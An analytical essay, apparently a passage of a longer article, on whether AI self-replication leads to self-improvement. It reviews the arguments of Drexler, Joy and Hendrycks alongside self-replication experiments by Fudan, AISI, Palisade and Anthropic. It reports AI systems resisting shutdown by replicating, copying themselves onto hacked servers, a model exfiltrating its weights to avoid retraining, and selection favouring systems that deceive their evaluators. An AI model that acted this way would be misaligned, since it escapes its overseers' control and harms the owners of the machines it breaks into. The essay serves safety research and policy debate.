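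In 2004, Eric Drexler withdrew much of his emphasis on replicators in a paper with Chris Phoenix. *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* argued that nanoscale manufacturing does not need free-living machines that copy themselves, because factories can make products, including parts for more factories, without being able to move about, live off natural materials or mutate. Phoenix and Drexler thought that people should prohibit anything like a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine, but that new weapons were a more pressing danger because they would be easier to build and more attractive to fund. The paper weakens the step from reproduction to multiplication without human help, since a factory that needs people to deliver its materials cannot keep multiplying on its own.

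*Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an April 2000 essay in *Wired* by Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, took up Drexler's earlier warning. Joy argued that robots, engineered organisms and nanotechnology share a danger that bombs do not have, because "one bot can become many, and quickly get out of control". His argument is about numbers, since a million copies of a harmful robot can do more harm than one, even if none is cleverer than the first.

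Elsewhere in the essay, Joy did move from copying to improvement. He wrote that once an intelligent robot exists, it is "only a small step" to a robot species, meaning a robot that can make "evolved copies of itself". But a robot that can make copies need not make evolved ones. For that, the copies would have to vary and something would have to select among them, and Joy did not explain how either would happen. He may have meant that an intelligent robot would redesign its offspring, but then the improvement would come from its intelligence rather than from copying, and the step would be a large one. His call to give up the most dangerous research does not depend on this passage, because uncontrolled copying would be reason enough for concern.

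### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the case for selection explicitly in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that AI systems will evolve where a version of Lewontin's conditions holds: the systems vary, later systems resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others.

Hendrycks argued that selection can act on AI systems even if they don't copy themselves, because companies build new systems from old ones, imitate their competitors and drop products that fail. If a company gives its AI more freedom and gains business as a result, other companies will be under pressure to do the same. He concluded that the most successful systems would probably have undesirable traits, such as a tendency to deceive people and to gain power. People are already trying to build more intelligent systems, and he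 worried about what other traits those systems would have. He did not claim that selection alone would make them intelligent.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Nobody plans which variants will survive in the wild, but breeders choose the animals they want, often docile ones. People with foresight choose which AI systems to develop and sell, so even fierce competition need not favour selfish systems. Boudry and Friederich agreed that AIs that reproduced without human supervision could become very dangerous.

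Selection for docility works only as well as people can detect it. Suppose that two kinds of AI agent are equally common and behave equally well in every safety test, but one kind breaks rules when nobody is checking and so finishes more work. If customers consider only the tests and the amount of work, and the ratio of rule-breakers to honest agents rises by 5 per cent with each generation of products, it will reach about 11 to 1 after 50 generations. A dog breeder can usually tell when a dog bites, but AI companies may find deception harder to observe, which strengthens Hendrycks's side of the argument.

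On the other hand, companies can change a system more radically than a breeder can change a dog. They can retrain it, rewrite its instructions or start again, so a fault in one product need not carry over to the next. How well the analogy with natural selection works depends on how much each new system takes from earlier ones and how much control people keep over what gets copied. Hendrycks's premises about variation and selection are reasonable for products in a competitive market, but his conclusion about which traits will prevail is less certain.

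### Popular accounts in which the steps disappear

Some recent accounts go directly from reproduction to improvement. *Von Neumann Self-Reproducing Automata*, an undated encyclopedia entry for general readers in the You On AI Field Guide, calls a machine that builds a more capable successor "the limiting case" of the self-reproduction that von Neumann's design permits. This wording makes improvement sound like the natural end point of reproduction.

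A limiting case is what we approach by changing something little by little, as a polygon approaches a circle when we give it more and more equal sides. As copying becomes more accurate, the offspring approach perfect copies, which are no better than their parents. As it becomes less accurate, they approach random designs, most of which would not work. Neither series ends in a machine that reliably builds something better. That would require adding an evaluator or a designer, and the guide's phrase includes neither.

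The entry also compares a trained AI model with von Neumann's description, because computers can both copy the model and run it. The comparison is fair for copying, but von Neumann's constructor builds the machine that the description specifies, whereas a computer running a language model produces text. That text might include a plan for a better model if the existing one is good enough at AI research, but the ability to copy and run a file does not supply that skill.

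The guide describes the debate more carefully. It reports the sceptics' view that people still direct most improvements in AI, so the process does not yet sustain itself. It also describes von Neumann's complexity threshold as a precondition for runaway growth, so crossing it would not guarantee such growth.

*A Biologist's Guide to Self-Replicating AI*, by the blogger alexwasburne, who has a doctorate in theoretical biology, starts from the origin of life. Small molecules began to replicate more than 3.6 billion years ago, and their descendants eventually became cells, then many-celled organisms with specialised parts. The essay traces this back to "the simple step of self-replication", but also credits surroundings whose resources made further evolution possible. This history only weakly supports a forecast of rapid improvement, because most of those 3.6 billion years passed before there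 were any animals.

According to the same essay, tools have replicated for most of human history, with people making the copies. Obsidian blades led to knives, spears and scalpels, and mobile phones replaced telephone boxes. As with Butler's watches, people decided which designs to reproduce.

Other journalists explain recursive self-improvement without any copying. The Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026) describes a loop in which version one of a model produces a more capable version two, which produces version three, with larger improvements each time. This explanation does not need selection among copies. The article claims that each gain speeds the next, but warns that such a system would probably face speed limits, at least at first. Whether those limits would soon give way is a question about AI research that evidence of self-replication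 would not settle.

### When improvement comes first

Some 2026 press reports reverse the argument. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, reports a concern that self-improving systems able to copy themselves would undergo a form of natural selection. According to the Romanian news site Digi24, which relayed the report, this selection would favour skill at getting computing resources, money and power in order to grow fastest.

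This version is stronger than the original in one way, because self-improvement can provide the variation that exact copying lacks. If two copies of a system work on different problems and each rewrites itself, they will soon differ. If their copies inherit the changes, and some versions get more computers to run on, those versions will become more common.

However, the versions that become more common need not be the ones that have improved most at other things. Suppose that one system spends all its effort on research and gets 5 per cent better at it each month, but never copies itself. Another never gets better at research, but acquires enough computing resources to double in number every three months. After two years, the first system is about three times as good at research as it was at the start. The second has become 256 systems, so more than 99 per cent of the population has not improved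 at research.

Selection might favour research if better research brought in more computers, but it might also favour theft, fraud or persuasion if those brought in computers more cheaply. A system that is already highly capable could then be dangerous even if selection never made it more capable. The reports therefore describe a possible change in what AI systems pursue, which is a different worry from ever-increasing intelligence.

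The systems could avoid some of this selection by sharing what they learn. If a thousand copies send their improvements to a central program that gives every copy the same update each night, lasting differences between them are unlikely to build up. A company could also allow only versions that pass its tests to make copies. Selection would then favour passing those tests, which may not be the same as being safe or useful.

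An AI system can also pass on traits without copying itself. Scribner mentions research in which some unwanted traits passed from one model to another through training data, and Digi24 attributes the work to Anthropic. If a company trains a new model on text that an old one wrote, the new model may pick up habits that nobody meant to pass on. It may also be much more capable because the company used a better design or more computing power. The company would then be the source of the improvement, even though the unwanted habits came from the old model.

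## Tests of AI systems that copy themselves, and what has been concluded from them

Language models can now make working copies of themselves on other machines, at least when a laboratory makes it easy. Researchers test for this ability mainly because a system with many copies could be hard to shut down. They rarely check whether a copy is better than the original, although some people assume that it is when they draw conclusions from the tests.

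### What a copied language model consists of

A model's weights do nothing without software to run them, just as von Neumann's description does nothing without a constructor. An agent also needs a scaffold that lets the model use tools. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) therefore defines self-replication as an agent setting up a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the agent's weights, its code and the software it runs on.

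The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines self-replication more narrowly in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, as models creating new copies of themselves "without being explicitly prompted to do so". Hardly any test has shown this, because researchers nearly always tell the model to copy itself. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) distinguish a system's capability to replicate from its propensity to try.

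Some agents can also copy themselves without copying the model they depend on. *Personality Self-Replicators* discusses agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and an open-source program that sends questions to a language model running elsewhere. Such an agent can replicate by copying the text files, but the copy stops working if the company that runs the model cuts it off. In Zuse's terms, this kind of agent needs a much larger frame than one that carries its own weights.

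### The Fudan study

In December 2024, four computer scientists at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that AI systems could already replicate themselves (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024). They tested two models that anyone can download, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion weights. They gave each model tools for running commands and told it to copy itself on the machine it was already using. A trial succeeded if the copy had the same functionality as the original, ran separately and stayed running.

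Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five of ten. With so few trials, luck could explain the difference. Neither model ever refused. In some failures, Llama did not account for its copy needing its own running language model. In another failed trial, the system shut down its own model by mistake.

The test setup provided much of what the models needed to copy themselves. The weights and code were already in a folder on the machine, which had eight powerful processors and could run two full systems at once. The models did not have to break into anything or find a computer to run on. In earlier trials, they had copied themselves to a second computer, but the researchers had provided that one too.

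For a trial to succeed, the replica only had to match the original. Pan and colleagues do mention "self-improvement potential", but they are describing what the system did during a trial. It needed to check whether a network connection was free, and the usual tools were missing, so it wrote its own program, which took about seven attempts to get right. When it had to check another connection later, it needed only two. The system learned this before the copy existed, so a copy that starts from the original files would have to learn it again unless something passed the experience on.

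The researchers also tried two worrying set-ups. In one, they added code to make the system replicate whenever it received a shutdown signal. The original stopped, but a replica with the same code kept running. In the other, they told the system to make a copy and tell the copy to do the same, which also worked.

A follow-up from the same group, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), explains that earlier evaluations had found less because they tested the separate skills that replication requires, while in the Fudan tests models had to carry out the whole process. *SOCK* (2025), a benchmark for self-replication, cites this follow-up for the finding that more capable models tend to get further in copying themselves. This finding doesn't imply that copying makes a model more capable.

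### AISI's tests of the separate steps

AISI's benchmark, RepliBench, tests the steps of self-replication separately. Its 20 evaluations cover getting a model's weights, getting computing power, installing the model, and keeping access to the machine. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying time on a cloud computer.

AISI reports results over time for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models had passed 60 per cent by the summer of 2025. The leading models did better at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at installing a copy and keeping it running.

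A model that averages 60 per cent on the tasks could replicate in far fewer than 60 per cent of attempts. If replication takes four steps, and the model has an independent 60 per cent chance at each, it will complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. The tasks are also simpler than their real equivalents, and AISI judged that current models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

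RepliBench scores the steps separately, so it can't show whether a finished copy would be better or worse than the original. The rise from 5 to 60 per cent is between different models, which companies had trained in the meantime. AISI also plots simplified self-replication and simplified AI research as separate skills, so readers can see progress in one without assuming progress in the other.

### Palisade's chain of copies

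In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an American organisation, added the step that the Fudan study had left out. They told agents to break into another computer and set up a working copy of themselves there. The version of Qwen 3.5 with 122 billion weights succeeded in 9 of 47 runs, or 19 per cent, excluding 77 runs in which it refused to take part. Counting refusals as failures lowers the rate to 7 per cent.

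The researchers then used successful copies to attack a second server, and copies made there to attack a third. The copies had the same weights as the original, so their results may not show whether replication improves or degrades a model.

| Runs in which Qwen did not refuse | Original, first server | Copy, second server | Copy of a copy, third server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took full control of the server | 64% | 94% | 96% |
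| Produced a working copy | 19% | 9% | 6% |

Each server had a different weakness, so the apparent improvement from parent to copy in the first row and the apparent decline in the second don't show that copying changed the model's hacking ability. For a fair comparison, the original and its copies would have to attack the same servers. Air and colleagues say only that the copies "mostly retain the agent's capabilities", as we would expect from identical weights.

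In another experiment, a smaller Qwen model started in Canada and copied itself in a chain to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. It received one prompt at the start and no human help after that. This shows that such a chain is possible, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often it would work.

The Claude and GPT models that Palisade tested run on their companies' computers and could not reach their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen instead. These models were therefore building a different system rather than replicating. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of runs against the first server, compared with 19 per cent for Qwen, so the system it installed was probably much worse at the task than Claude itself. This is the kind of decline expected from von Neumann's argument about factories, in which a machine builds something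 simpler than itself.

Success rates rose sharply between generations of models. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent. GPT-5 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33 per cent. Anthropic and OpenAI made these gains by training new models.

The test servers were easy targets. Each had one simple weakness and no defences, and exposed login details that real web applications rarely do. The agents also did not have to search for a target. Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable machines with suitable processors and enough storage would probably be the main obstacle outside a laboratory.

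### Anthropic's small models and television boxes

In a post of 12 October 2026, Anthropic considered whether a model could avoid needing a data centre by running on cheap household devices, which are common and often badly secured. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, the company tested the parts of this idea in separate experiments.

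In one experiment, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, set itself up on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware. In another, 15 television boxes costing about $55 each together ran a Google model with 26 billion weights. They produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a 1,000-token plan would take about 43 minutes to write.

A third experiment tested whether models could spread across a network of eight simulated devices that the researchers had deliberately left open. GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion weights, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But the devices were too small to run GLM-5.2, so it stayed on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 8 billion weights, on them. Tom's Hardware points out that none of the models small enough to fit on the devices could spread reliably.

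Some press reports did not distinguish between these experiments. The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* describes the test with television boxes, then says the models could replicate across a test network, as if the same small model had done both. A Tom's Hardware headline refers to a worm that could "self-improve and spread", although the article itself describes the results of the spreading test carefully.

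The research offers some evidence of self-improvement. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* reports that copies of a model could pass notes to their successors, and that later copies were better than earlier ones at setting up the software.

This is the best evidence in these studies of a copy surpassing its original, and the gain came from the notes, which recorded what earlier copies had learned. Von Neumann suggested in 1952 that a machine might similarly write its experience into its own description. A single agent that worked on one device after another and kept its notes might have improved just as much. Researchers would have to compare such an agent with the copies to measure what copying added.

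Anthropic expects that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, a model small enough to run on cheap devices will be able to replicate by the end of 2026. This forecast is about progress in training models, since replicators are not yet producing better versions of themselves.

### "The essential step"

Pan and colleagues begin their abstract by calling self-replication without human help "the essential step for AI to outsmart the human beings". In their introduction, however, they write that the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers drew up in 2017, warn that the ability "to self-replicate and self-improve" is sufficient for AI to outsmart people one day. The abstract omits self-improvement and replaces "sufficient" with "essential".

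Even if the two abilities together were enough, copying might not be essential. A system on one very powerful computer could outsmart people without copying itself, as Good's ultraintelligent machine would. Copying alone would not be enough either, because a thousand copies of a weak chess program that all play the same moves will each lose to a grandmaster.

The Asilomar principle is more carefully worded than the paraphrase. It calls for strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. This wording covers the danger from a large number of systems without implying that those systems will be better.

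The experiments don't support the sentence in the abstract either. Pan and colleagues stressed that their two models had fewer weights and ranked lower on ability tests than the then-leading models. If such models can replicate, replication is a poor sign that a system is about to outsmart people. The experiments better support another of the paper's warnings, that copies could spread across many computers and become an uncontrolled population.

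### How security researchers replied

The experts reporters consulted disagreed about Anthropic's post. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that running a small model on cheap televisions is not a security crisis. Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) quotes him calling the post an "interesting technical paper with more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said that the chance of AI models spreading by themselves was "not zero", but that nobody yet knew how likely it was.

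Michael Bailey, who has studied worms and networks of hijacked devices since the early 2000s, objected to the term "self-replicating". A traditional worm puts a complete copy of itself on each machine, but he expects most devices in an AI-controlled network to hold only a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere. The research group cleverhans describes an experimental AI worm with a similar arrangement, in which machines with little computing power send questions to hijacked machines that can run the model.

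Bailey also told Engadget that AI would change the economics of attacks without making new kinds of attack possible. He recommends familiar defences, such as fixing known weaknesses, isolating devices and choosing good passwords. Chris Canal, who runs a company that evaluates AI models, took the forecast more seriously. He would have begun to really worry around the summer of 2027, but thought Anthropic might know more than he did. Engadget suggested that the post might be marketing, since Anthropic filed to go public soon afterwards. Canal thought it more likely that AI companies fear one another's recklessness.

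These replies dispute how soon AI systems will spread by themselves and how much that would add to existing threats. Answering either question doesn't require knowing whether the copies would become more intelligent.

### Why copying can be dangerous without improvement

Mirai, a program that spread to routers, cameras and other household devices, caused serious damage in 2016 without any artificial intelligence. Criminals used the infected devices to flood other computers with traffic. One attack disrupted Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and made Amazon, Reddit and Twitter unreachable for many people in the United States and parts of Europe. Mirai did this without improving itself, and people had to adapt it to each new type of processor.

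An AI system that spreads in the same way might adapt to new devices without human help. Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, told reporters that he was troubled by the prospect of a worm that could improvise. But a worm can improvise without improving, because a model whose weights never change can still respond differently to a camera and a television, using abilities it already has.

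Replication can also make up for unreliability. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, quotes research on a worm whose individual attacks often fail but which persists by "continuously self-replicating into a swarm". At the 6 per cent success rate on Palisade's third server, a copy that made one attempt an hour would produce an average of 1.44 working copies in a day. Because that is more than one, the copies could still spread if each ran for a day before anyone removed it.

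Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. But the calculation assumes an endless supply of servers that are as vulnerable as those in the laboratory and have hardware that can run the model. If every suitable server already has a copy or has had its vulnerability fixed, each copy makes fewer than one new copy on average, and the population shrinks.

Shutting down such a population is harder than shutting down one machine. Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self replicate onto new machines* (2026) explains that disconnecting an infected computer would not be enough if the AI had already made working copies elsewhere. Suppose defenders clean 99 per cent of a million infected machines, and the number infected doubles every week when the AI has room to spread. The remaining 10,000 could become a million again in less than seven weeks, even if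 every copy of the AI were identical to the first.

Identical copies share the same weaknesses. If every copy relies on one flaw in one kind of device, fixing that flaw everywhere stops them all. A varied population would be harder to eliminate. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's worst case is a swarm of different models that run on different hardware and spread in different ways.

Landymore, in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, repeats a warning that before long "no one would be able to shut down a rogue AI". An AI system would need a reason to escape as well as the ability. AISI found no spontaneous attempts to replicate, but Air and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which models tried to under particular conditions. In one, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its makers would retrain it to comply with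 harmful requests. When given the opportunity, it copied its weights out in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition.

A person could also start the process deliberately. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts say they worry more about criminals using AI agents than about AI running wild by itself. A criminal's AI agent would need no wish to survive, because its operator would tell it to spread.

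### Red lines and company policies

Rules can cover both self-replication and self-improvement without implying that one leads to the other. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed that AI systems should not be able to copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help. A system would violate the proposed rule by doing either.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in the same year, makes a slightly different distinction. Recital 110, in the section explaining the law's purpose, mentions the risks of models that copy themselves and of models that train other models. A model can train another without copying itself, and the new model may be better or worse than the one that trained it.

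AI companies once gave self-replication a prominent place in their safety policies. Pan and colleagues note that OpenAI's 2023 framework listed it as a critical risk. Anthropic's early policy required stronger safeguards for a model that showed early signs of the ability, defined as a 50 per cent success rate on a set of tasks.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both reduced the importance they give to self-replication. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic made it a "checkpoint" in 2024, which did not by itself require stronger safeguards, and removed it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it from the abilities it tracks to those it only researches, so a high score no longer delays a release. Both companies treat a model's ability to do AI research separately from its ability to replicate.

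The separation makes sense because a model may be good at installing software but poor at research, or the reverse. It doesn't show that replication deserves less attention. A company's rules on hacking may not fully cover the danger. The company might reasonably argue that they do, since a model has to be good at hacking to spread, but they may miss a model that spreads by buying computing power with stolen money, or one that runs on devices with almost no security. Success rates in Palisade's tests rose steeply while these policies were becoming less strict.

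### What a copy would need in order to improve itself

To improve itself, an AI system that has escaped onto other computers would still need changes to try, a way to tell which ones help, and a way to keep those. It would also need enough computing power to do this, beyond what it needs to run.

The LessWrong post *adaptive agentic worms are here* suggests that a swarm of AI worms could explore many different prompts and scaffolds at once without modifying its weights, and that this might even lead to an intelligence explosion. The post compares the process to human culture and technology, which have made people much more capable while their brains have stayed mostly the same.

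A system can improve without new weights, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, but its researchers supplied the tasks, the scoring and the computing power. A swarm of self-copying systems would have to find or build all of these itself.

Spreading would be the easiest task to evaluate, because an agent can usually tell whether a copy is running. Even so, small improvements would be hard to distinguish from luck. If a new prompt raised the success rate from 6 to 9 per cent, agents would need about 1,200 attempts with the old prompt and 1,200 with the new one to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A single agent making one attempt an hour would need 100 days. A thousand agents that pooled their results could finish in less than three hours.

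Copies could therefore greatly speed up this search if they tried different things and shared the results. But one comparison would use up 2,400 vulnerable targets, and the copies' messages would give defenders something to look for. The search would also make the system better at spreading. To get better at mathematics or AI research, it would need to test itself on those subjects, which would take computing power it could otherwise use to make copies.

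Self-improvement would be very slow on cheap devices. If an agent needs a million tokens to design and test one change, Anthropic's 15 television boxes would take about a month to produce them. Retraining the weights would usually take much more memory and computation than running the model, and Bailey notes that Anthropic did not attempt it. A system that reached data-centre processors would be less limited, but their owners would have more reason to notice.

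The easiest way for a replicating system to become more capable may be to switch to a better model that somebody else has trained. In a minority of Palisade's successful runs, the agent downloaded the published Qwen weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, although nobody had suggested it. It downloaded the same model, but an agent might download a newer one. A version of Qwen 3.5 with 35 billion weights completed no copies in 25 runs, while its successor of the same size completed 4 in 31. A system that upgraded itself this way would spread more effectively, but it would depend on people to keep publishing better models, just as Tipler's space probe depended on its makers to send new plans.
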